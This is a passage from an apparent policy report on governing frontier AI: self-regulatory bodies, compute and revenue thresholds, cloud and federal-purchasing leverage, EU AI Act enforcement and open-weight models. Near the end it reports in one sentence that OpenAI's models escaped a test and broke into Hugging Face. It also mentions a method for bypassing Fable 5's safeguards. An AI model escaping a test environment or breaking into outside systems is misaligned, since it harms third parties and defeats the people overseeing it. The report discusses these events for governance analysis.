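Regulators can fill the remaining gaps by designation. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It considers factors such as test results and the number of users. Thomas's narrower version, aimed at companies built to evade the rules, would cover the sister companies in the earlier example, but probably not a startup that made a small, dangerous model for ordinary commercial reasons.

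Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes penalties for attempts to "circumvent" the pause, including up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Such an attempt could be hard to prove if the smaller model was also cheaper to build and run.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose covering developers based on features of the company, such as its total spending on AI research and development. They argue that many risks come from how a company works, including how it guards its models against theft and uses them internally, rather than from the properties of one finished model. A spending threshold also counts money spent on experiments, distillation and reinforcement learning, so a company gains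 little by shifting compute among them. And it spares small firms and university researchers who could not afford heavy compliance costs.

One objection to a threshold based on company size is that a small company can build a dangerous model. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that it might then need another law. Thomas, who would cover startups too, thinks the cost of taking part would be trivial compared with what they spend on compute. A company threshold also doesn't determine which of a covered company's models need testing, so the regulator still needs some criterion for models.

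Whether a law measures spending or revenue can determine which developers count as large. New York's original law covered a developer that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute in total. The amendment replaced this with the $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Consider a startup with no large affiliates that spends $800 million on compute, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and has $40 million in revenue. It would have been a large developer under the original law but is only a frontier developer under the amended one, so it need not publish a safety plan or file a disclosure statement.

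The startup would still have to publish a basic report on its model and notify the state of serious incidents within 72 hours. But the clause that lets New York's attorney general seek civil penalties for breaking these duties applies only to large frontier developers.

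## Using chips, cloud services and government contracts to bring in holdouts

Without a statute, a developer far above every compute threshold can still ignore a body like SAFA. But it needs chips to train a model and customers to pay for it, so its suppliers and buyers could press it to join. A company or agency acts as a gatekeeper if developers depend on it and it refuses to deal with non-members. Futures brokers do this under NFA's Bylaw 1101, and the nuclear utilities' insurer does something similar when it asks for INPO's evaluations.

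### Chip makers

Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train large models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. If either company sold only to SRO members, few developers could avoid joining.

In November 2026, Nvidia told data center operators that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Nvidia could also require SRO membership in its contracts, but it would lose sales, and its CEO, Jensen Huang, opposed the idea of an AI regulator.

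Current law gives the government little power to make Nvidia sell only to approved developers. The Commerce Department's main power over chips comes from export law, and a sale to a developer in Texas is not an export. Where export law does apply, it reaches far into the supply chain. Under a November 2026 rule, a chip factory needs a license to transfer certain advanced chips unless their designer is "approved" or "authorized", as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. A similar list of approved developers would need a new statute. The list would also work slowly, because chips last for years and a holdout could keep using the ones it had. Google designs its own chips and would not need Nvidia's.

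### Cloud providers

A developer without enough chips can rent them from a cloud provider, usually Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, Google about $114.5 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). A company that depends this heavily on three suppliers could not easily stay out of an industry regulator if all three required it to join.

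Cloud providers can also identify a large training run before it starts. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. Finishing in 90 days requires about 32,000 chips and, at $2 per chip-hour, costs about $140 million. Few customers place such large orders, so a provider could ask only those customers for proof of membership. A developer could split the run between two providers, in which case someone would have to combine the two orders to see its full size.

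Providers have little reason to check customers voluntarily. A provider that turns away a $140 million customer loses it to a competitor that doesn't check, and antitrust law limits what the providers may agree among themselves. Amazon and Google are also among Anthropic's largest shareholders, so they would be enforcing the rule on a company they partly own, or on its rivals. Many of Anthropic's commitments are non-cancelable or require it to pay whether or not it uses the computers, so a condition that applied only to new contracts could take years to affect it.

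### The customer-identification rule of 2024

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make cloud providers check their customers. According to Mayer Brown (2024), providers would have needed a program for identifying customers, like those banks have, and would have had to report foreign customers that used their services to train large AI models. The rule would also have let Commerce restrict cloud dealings with people or places involved in malicious cyber activity.

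The Commerce Department based its proposed know-your-customer rule for cloud providers on two executive orders, one from 2021 on foreign cyberattacks and one from 2023 on AI, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

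The rule would not have required American developers to join anything, because its reporting duties concerned foreigners. But providers would have had to confirm which customers were American, and they could have used the same process to ask a large customer for proof of membership.

In November 2026 Commerce put the duty on chip suppliers instead. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide companies based in China and certain other countries with computing power of more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the speed assumed above, that many chips would need about ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so the limit is far below the scale of frontier training.

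Two features of the rule would suit a membership check. It adds together linked data centers, so a firm can't avoid it by splitting one data center into several. And if a data center refuses to give information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026), so the supplier can't protect itself by not asking.

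The Commerce Department's authority over cloud computing is uncertain even when the customers are foreign. The department used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought existing law did not, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Applying export law to an American company that rents American computers would be even harder.

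### Developers with their own data centers

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI run their own data centers, so a condition on cloud services would have little effect on Meta, the best-known company outside the SAFA plan. It would mostly affect startups and other developers that rent computing power, including Anthropic, which is already helping to set SAFA up. Pressure on companies with their own data centers would have to come from chip makers or customers.

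### Federal purchasing conditions

The federal government is the largest single customer that could insist on membership. A 1949 law lets the president set purchasing policies that promote economy and efficiency. That power has limits, and several federal courts blocked a 2021 order that would have required contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19. A standard for the models that agencies buy is easier to defend than a rule about what else the seller does or which organizations it joins. Thomas proposes the safer option, with agencies requiring compliance with SRO standards that CAISI had approved.

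The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for many agencies, put a new clause for language models into effect on October 19, 2026. Its main duties, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, require a contractor to report security incidents within 72 hours, keep government data separate from other customers' data, and disclose whether anyone has modified the model to meet a foreign government's requirements. The government may also run its own safety and bias tests on a model and may suspend the model's use at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

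The clause does not require contractors to join any safety body. GSA could add such a condition quickly, and a later administration could remove it just as quickly, because GSA issued the current clause as a "deviation" from its regulations and left formal rulemaking for later.

The first draft of GSA's AI contract clause, from March 2026, would have conflicted with an SRO's rules. It barred a model from refusing a request because of the contractor's "discretionary policies" and gave the government a license to use the system for "any lawful" purpose, according to Gibson Dunn (2026). If a voluntary SRO told its members to make their models refuse certain requests, the government could have treated that rule as a discretionary policy, because no law required the refusals. The June draft dropped the broad license (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026).

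### How much revenue a federal condition puts at stake

Direct federal sales are a small part of a large developer's income. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave four AI companies, including Anthropic, contracts worth up to $200 million each. The full $200 million would equal about 0.4% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which was $47 billion by May 2026. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a brief written for Congress by Harris and Cho, reports only one other federal award to the company in the public spending database, $18,960 from the State Department.

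Other companies that sell to the government add to the pressure on holdouts. The design company Figma sells federal agencies products with features built on Anthropic's Claude models. In May 2026 it told investors that a ban on Anthropic could harm those sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). If agencies accepted only models that met SRO standards, companies like Figma would have to avoid a holdout's models, at least in the products they sell to the government. They could still use those models in their own offices, because GSA's clause generally does not cover a contractor's internal systems.

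### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The government has already used this pressure against a developer it disagreed with. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic asked for two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, after negotiations failed, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and that military contractors could not conduct "any commercial activity" with it.

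Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement barred every company that supplied the military from doing business with Anthropic. That would have cut Anthropic off from the computers it rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are all military contractors. Anthropic said it could lose billions of dollars, according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*.

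The department made its designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation and the wider ban on contractors. She called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable to worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority also held that the statute does not require a supplier to have bad intentions, a point on which the dissenting judge disagreed.

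The department can therefore keep Anthropic's products out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but it can't stop contractors from dealing with the company outside that work. In mid-November, Anthropic was still contesting the D.C. Circuit's ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

An SRO that relied on federal purchasing would face the same danger, because its members might lose military work for following a safety rule that the Defense Department disliked. Seventeen former national security officials made a similar point when they asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider. They wrote that no company can promise safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes" may lead to a designation, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The department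 can answer that any buyer may reject a product that could fail when soldiers need it, but that justifies buying another model, not punishing companies that use Claude in unrelated work.

The dispute also suggests that a purchasing condition may not persuade a determined holdout. Anthropic kept its two exceptions, and its annualized revenue rose from $14 billion in February to $47 billion in May. It could have grown that much without any federal customers.

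### The order against Fable 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to act within hours, without using a membership rule or a purchasing contract. Anthropic had released its Fable 5 model to the public on June 9 and a related model, Mythos 5, to a small group of security organizations. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12 it received an order to deny both models to every foreign national, including those in the United States and those among its own employees. In response, it disabled both models for all customers.

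The order gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. It said the method had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

Commerce did not publish the order. It most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it tell a company by private letter that certain activities need a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that Commerce often sends such letters about chips, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

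Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively and address them, among other commitments, according to the German broadcaster DW. Commerce got these safety commitments in 18 days. It could in principle press a holdout to follow an SRO's standards in the same way, although a court might question how joining an industry body relates to exports.

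Officials choose which developers to put under such pressure, and other developers can't tell what they would have to do to avoid a similar order. One commentator told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, cited by Ramzanali and Lenhart, describe this kind of "presidential regulation" as less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rules.

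### A levy that non-members also pay

Thomas proposes funding the SRO through a charge on compute providers, which would pass it on to their customers. A holdout that rented chips would then help fund the SRO without joining it. Electricity suppliers similarly pass NERC's costs on to their customers. A compulsory charge needs an act of Congress, and Thomas wants the statute to set a minimum and maximum percentage.

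He does not propose a rate, but a levy could raise large sums. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A 0.5% levy on all of that spending would have raised about $45 million.

The effect on free riding is smaller. In the example of the ten firms, suppose $200,000 of each member's $1 million compliance cost is dues. If every firm had to pay a levy instead of dues, a holdout's profit would fall from $3.4 million to $3.2 million. With three firms already outside, a typical member earns $3.29 million and would now stay. With four outside, it earns $3.03 million and would still leave. Holdouts would no longer save on dues, but they would still avoid the larger cost of tests, staff and delays.

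Thomas does not say whether a company that runs its own data centers counts as a compute provider. If it doesn't, Meta could avoid most of the charge, while a drug company that rented chips to study proteins would have to pay. Congress could close this gap by applying the charge to in-house computing, valued at market prices.

### A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows a first step that does not need Congress. Under section 708, the president can invite companies to make a voluntary agreement after finding a possible threat to national defense. The attorney general must also find that no agreement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. Companies then have a defense against antitrust claims over actions they take to carry out the agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate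 the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic.

In Thomas's plan, developers would use such an agreement to form an early version of the SRO. They would write testing guidelines and send them to CAISI for approval. Agencies could then make following those guidelines a condition of federal contracts. The agreement would let competitors plan common tests with less legal risk, but no one would have to sign it. Thomas expects early members to benefit by shaping rules that later become law, which gives a holdout a reason to join only if it thinks Congress will eventually enact them.

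### A new developer's path to its first release

A hypothetical startup shows how these measures would work together. The example assumes that cloud providers ask large customers for proof of SRO membership, a 0.5% levy applies, and Congress has adopted Thomas's rules on membership and testing. It also assumes that companies hosting models must check for SRO certificates, which Thomas proposes only for foreign models. No such proof of membership is required today.

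| Stage | What the startup must show | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Rents 500 chips for a month, for $720,000 | Nothing, though it pays $3,600 in levy | Nobody |
| Rents 32,000 chips for 90 days | Proof of membership, or of an application | Cloud provider |
| Passes 10^26 FLOP in training | Membership | Supervising agency |
| Lets its own staff use the model | A pass in the safety evaluations | SRO |
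| Releases the model through another company's platform | Proof of membership and a certificate for the model | Host |
| Sells to a federal agency | Proof that it meets the approved standards | Contracting officer |

A delay would cost the most at the second stage. If the startup had already reserved the 32,000 chips, each month spent waiting for admission to the SRO would cost it about $46 million. A provider should therefore accept a pending application in place of membership. Otherwise, the SRO's existing members could hold back a competitor by processing its paperwork slowly.

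A richer startup could avoid the cloud provider's check before training by building its own data center, and the host's check by releasing the model only through its own website and servers. Without federal customers, it would also avoid the contracting officer's check. That would leave only the two checks based on the membership statute, at the third and fourth stages.

### Objections about cost and private policing

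Critics can argue that all this would burden startups most. Thomas replies that taking part costs little compared with frontier computing, which holds for companies that train frontier models. If joining and testing cost the startup $3 million, that would be about 2% of its $140 million chip bill. But the argument doesn't cover small companies that build products on other developers' models. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells document software to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under GSA's March draft, the company would have had to vouch for its model supplier's compliance with every part of the clause, even though it used the model under standard terms it couldn't negotiate.

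GSA's final clause is milder. A contractor must pass duties on only to subcontractors that handle government data, and it can rely partly on the subcontractors' own attestations and existing audits. But the contractor remains responsible for a model it doesn't control, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). A public list of compliant models would spare small companies most of this work.

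A second objection is that private companies would be acting as police. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected to the 2024 cloud rule partly because providers would have had to demand identity documents from their American customers as well. The group also said in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that the rule would have made providers give the government customer information that a federal privacy law protects. A membership check could avoid most of these problems by applying only to orders large enough for a frontier training run, which very few customers place.

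The providers' own interests are harder to deal with. Google and Amazon also develop models, and a request for proof of membership would reveal that a competitor was about to start a large training run. A provider could also refuse a rival on the pretext that its paperwork was not in order. The supervising agency could reduce both problems by keeping the list of members itself and giving providers only a yes or no answer. The provider would still see the size of the order, as it does now. If a provider wrongly refused a developer, the developer would also need a quick appeal to the agency. An adviser turned away by a futures broker has no such appeal.

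## Open-weight developers and foreign laboratories

Conditions on American cloud services and federal contracts have no effect on a laboratory that trains its models in Hangzhou and sells nothing to American agencies. If that laboratory also publishes its models' weights (their trained parameters), anyone can download, run and alter the models, and the laboratory cannot take them back. An American company that publishes weights is subject to American law, but copies of its model soon spread beyond anyone's control. A foreign company that keeps its weights private can still fix or withdraw its model, but an American enforcer may be unable to make it do so. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI raise both problems because they are Chinese companies that publish weights.

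Hassabis wants his proposed standards body to cover every frontier model, foreign or American, open or closed. He does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models, as the South African news site TechCentral points out.

### Certificates for closed foreign models

Thomas would regulate the American companies through which foreign developers reach their customers. For closed models, Congress would forbid cloud hosts, resellers and deployers from providing access unless the SRO had certified the version offered in the United States. Cloud hosts run the model on their own computers, resellers sell other companies a connection to it for their software, and deployers build it into their own products.

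Suppose a Korean laboratory offers a closed model through an American cloud provider. Even if the laboratory ignores the SRO's letters, the provider must obey an American statute and drop the model until the SRO certifies it. The laboratory must then take the tests or lose the provider's customers, much as an adviser must join the National Futures Association or lose its broker.

The rule would not stop someone from using the laboratory's own website. Thomas accepts this because determined users can get around a block on a foreign site. He expects the rule to reach companies better than individuals, and argues that companies account for most of the use and much of the risk. His argument is less reassuring about deliberate misuse, since a person planning a cyberattack has little reason to use a corporate account.

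Thomas also argues against giving foreign developers a vote in the SRO. Foreign nationals cannot get the security clearances that sensitive cyber and biological tests would require. He adds that Congress would never let a Chinese firm vote on rules for models used in the United States, or test the hacking abilities of an American model, and that it would be right to refuse.

These reasons apply more strongly to DeepSeek than to Canada's Cohere or France's Mistral. Congress could let firms from allied countries vote on ordinary rules, such as the format of incident reports, while keeping them out of classified testing. Under Thomas's design, Cohere would have even less say than a small American competitor, which could at least vote for the industry's governors.

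### The European Union's direct duties

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the foreign developer itself. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A provider based outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps the model's documents and answers the European Commission's questions. The arrangement resembles statutory registration because the provider doesn't have to join any organization.

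Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks of large-scale harm, such as biological attacks or loss of control over a model, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). These duties may apply even to a model that its developer never releases, as Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

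Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to providers with less than €500 million in revenue. A laboratory with €100 million in revenue could therefore be fined up to 15% of it, while one with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

A fine is hard to collect from a company with no office or assets in Europe. The Commission can also evaluate a model and restrict access to it, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Like the threat to delist Chinese companies in New York, the threat to restrict access works only on a developer that wants to be in the market.

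A developer could instead declare its model off limits to Europeans. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that still builds the model into a product for the EU market counts as the model's provider. The provider's duties then pass to a firm that chose to do business in Europe, which makes the EU's method similar to Thomas's.

### Who signed the EU code, and the first enforcement

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that providers can sign to show how they comply with the Act. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to providers of the most advanced models. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta announced that month that it would not sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty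 and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

Refusing to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes little difference to a company, because the AI Act binds signatories and non-signatories alike. Meta, which refused, has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. By contrast, a developer that doesn't join SAFA has no obligations to it.

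Chinese developers also did not sign a separate EU code on labeling AI-generated content, although Meta signed that one. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026) describes them as caught between two governments. Signing EU codes could help them sell in Europe, but expanding there might conflict with Chinese limits on sending advanced models abroad. Chinese auditors faced the same kind of conflict when American inspectors asked for their files.

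The Commission used its new powers within a month, when it sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, though other accounts give August 29. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, says the requests assumed that companies had already appointed a representative and either signed the code or found another way to comply.

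One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Commission, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies received requests too. The Commission has not named the recipients, so outsiders cannot tell how well the Chinese firms cooperated.

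In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including how many had happened and which had affected the EU. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging the Commission to go further, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The Commission does not appear to have fined a provider or removed a model by early December.

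The letter also criticizes the Act for basing its strictest duties on what providers say about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began. By comparison, the PCAOB sent almost that many people to Hong Kong to inspect two audit firms.

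### Five places to control an open-weight model

*Release* is the only point at which a rule can cover every later copy. A government can require tests before a developer publishes weights, and can forbid publication if the model fails. Afterwards the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. (AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models.)

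The United States does not use this point even for its own companies. The Trump administration's voluntary review of new frontier models reportedly exempts open-weight models made by American companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). An American developer could therefore avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, which is the only kind of release that nobody can reverse.

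China may start to control releases itself. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed requiring licenses to export the weights and other core technology of leading models. The draft covers models that took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, have at least two trillion parameters, or rank among the world's top ten. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that models already public would be exempt, so developers have a reason to publish before the rule is final.

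According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), China's draft controls do not restrict selling access to a model over the internet. If Beijing adopts them, Chinese developers may publish fewer weights and sell more access to closed models. An American certification rule would work better on closed models, because their developers can change or withdraw them after release.

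*Hosting sites* such as Hugging Face let people find and download model weights. A rule could make a site remove a model or identify everyone who downloads it. Removal slows the spread, but anyone who already has the file can post it elsewhere. Just Security argues that requiring developers to identify their users would destroy open access and do little about domestic misuse. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) says that a complete ban on downloads may not be lawful.

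Cloud providers can drop a model from the list they offer to customers, but it is harder for them to stop a customer from renting ordinary machines and loading the weights. A model with two trillion parameters needs about 2,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, or 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At $2 per chip-hour, those chips cost $50 an hour. A membership check aimed at customers who rent 32,000 chips to train a model would not cover a customer who rents 25 to run one.

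*Enterprise deployers*, the companies that put models into products, are easier to reach because they have addresses, customers and contracts, and they stand to lose more than a model is worth to them. A rule can require them to use only approved models, keep records and sign statements that an agency can check later. The federal government can go further with its own purchases. Sharma reports that a December 2025 defense law ordered DeepSeek's models removed from Pentagon systems within 30 days, and that every limit Congress has enacted works through government purchasing.

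*Private users* are almost impossible to regulate. A government can punish someone who uses a model to commit a crime, but it usually finds out only after the harm is done. Smaller models can run on a home computer without any host or cloud provider.

The Trump administration has reportedly considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. It also considered putting Moonshot on the Entity List, which would restrict the company's access to American technology. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the administration had listed no Chinese open-weight developer by mid-October. Such measures punish a company for where it comes from or how it built its model, so passing a safety test would not lift them. The same is true of the November 2026 rule on renting American chips, which is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around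 limits on chip sales (VOA, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*).

### What the EU's open-source exemption leaves in place

The EU does not require providers of open-source models to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that use the models, and foreign providers of these models do not need a representative in the EU. All open-source providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

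The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates, as cited by ChinaTalk, that the Chinese models with the most training compute used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Their developers must therefore meet the full set of duties, even though they give the weights away.

A model can also lose the exemption if its license is restrictive, because the Commission's guidelines require that people be free to use, change and share the model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 under a license that requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. The guidelines treat extra conditions for large users as a restriction, so Kimi K3 would probably not qualify as open source under the Act.

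This gives the Commission a company to question and fine, though it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. That power matters more if the company earns money in Europe, as open-weight developers often do. Alibaba uses its free Qwen models to attract customers to its cloud service, and Moonshot's income from selling access to its models reportedly tripled after it released Kimi K3.

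Market restrictions would also hurt European companies. Siemens has built Qwen into its software for managing product designs, and Huxiu reports that other companies have cut their AI running costs by more than 90% after switching to Chinese models. If Europe blocked a free model, much of the harm would fall on Europeans who had built products on it.

### A registry of cleared models

Thomas would put the duty for open-weight models on the American deployer, because a foreign developer that gives its weights away has no reason to comply. Unless deployers shared the testing, each would have to test the same model. If testing cost $500,000 and 200 companies wanted to use the model, they would spend $100 million in total.

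He therefore suggests that the supervising agency keep a public registry. The agency would test an open-weight model once, at public expense, and list it if it passed. If it failed, someone could propose a fix and pay for a new test. Companies could deploy only listed models, and each would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not fine-tuned its copy to weaken the safeguards or add dangerous abilities. The agency, rather than the SRO, would run this system.

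The agency could download the weights and test them on its own premises without the developer's consent, so it would not face the obstacle the PCAOB faced in China. CAISI has already assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and found that it probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at the time. But published weights do not show how the developer trained the model or what it keeps for internal use.

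The attestation is simple for a company that runs the original file, since the agency can check that the company's copy matches it. But many companies choose open models because they can adapt them. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and the agency cannot tell from the changed file whether the change was harmless. Training on harmless material can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident, so an honest company could sign a false statement unless it tested its own version.

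The agency would also have to decide whether to test models with or without their safeguards. If it tested them with safeguards, it could approve a model whose safeguards others can easily remove. If it tested them without, it might have to refuse the most useful open models. This is already a practical problem. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

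A sensible registry might use both tests for different purposes. The company's safeguards matter for a customer-service product, because ordinary customers cannot alter the model. Only the model's underlying abilities matter when someone downloads the weights, but the registry has no power over that person. Refusing to list a model would keep it out of American products, but criminals could still download it.

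### How far open models trail closed ones

A regulator could safely leave out open models if they were years behind closed ones. AISI measured the gap in mid-2026 using two kinds of cyber test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The second is a set of simulated attacks on whole networks. The main simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

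| Test | Open-weight model | Closest closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Network attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI puts less weight on the network results because they come from fewer tests. At the developers' advertised prices, a network run that cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

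Measures of general ability show a similar gap. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put it at four to eight months, and Epoch AI estimated an average of about three months in 2025.

If a regulator kept a new closed model off the market in January because it could carry out serious cyberattacks, anyone might be able to download an equally capable open model between May and August, according to AISI's 2026 figures. A rule requiring tests only for closed models would therefore provide a few months of protection. Those months are useful because defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything similar. But the rule would also give companies a reason to switch to untested models.

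The estimate may not hold for the next generation of models. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Its tests also cover only cyberattacks, so they do not measure how close open models are to closed ones in biology.

A compute threshold could accidentally exclude Chinese models. ChinaTalk reports that by October 20, 2026, no released Chinese model had reached an estimated 10^26 FLOP, the threshold Thomas proposes for membership. If that threshold also applied to foreign models, it would exclude GLM-5.2 and every other Chinese model on the market, even though some match closed models released only months earlier. The EU's lower threshold covers the largest Chinese models. The Chinese models are a strong reason to adopt Thomas's capability test early.

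### The case for keeping models open

AISI warns about the risks of open-weight models but also lists their benefits. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patients' data to anyone. A company can adapt a model to its work, and the developer cannot change or shut down the company's copy. Researchers can study the weights directly, which some safety research requires.

The order against Fable 5 made these advantages more persuasive abroad. Foreign customers lost a leading American model overnight because of a dispute in Washington, while a downloaded model would have kept working. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, argues that broad access makes AI more secure than technical barriers do.

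American companies also object to broad limits. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter opposing them. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest, while many of the others want cheap models to build on. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that a mix of open and closed models would let defensive tools spread widely, and that policymakers should focus on the firms that provide access to models. This resembles Thomas's focus on hosts and deployers, but the essay opposes export controls and doesn't propose his licensing system.

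Supporters of open models also formed their own body, the Open Secure AI Alliance, on July 27, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Within about a week, the alliance had more than 120 members, including Nvidia, Cisco, Intel and Visa. Its first proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), would let organizations confidentially report security incidents, misbehaving AI agents and near misses. The alliance would analyze the reports, warn those affected and identify safeguards that keep failing across its membership, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

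INPO does something similar for nuclear plants, but it also inspects its members. SAFE would not test a model before release or stop anyone from publishing it. It would also learn little about misuse on private machines, because the people responsible would not report themselves.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined by early August and are now planning SAFA. The industry could end up with one voluntary body led by the largest closed developers and another led by companies that favor open models. A shared channel for incident reports would help both, since an AI agent can attack any company's systems.

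### Recognizing another country's tests

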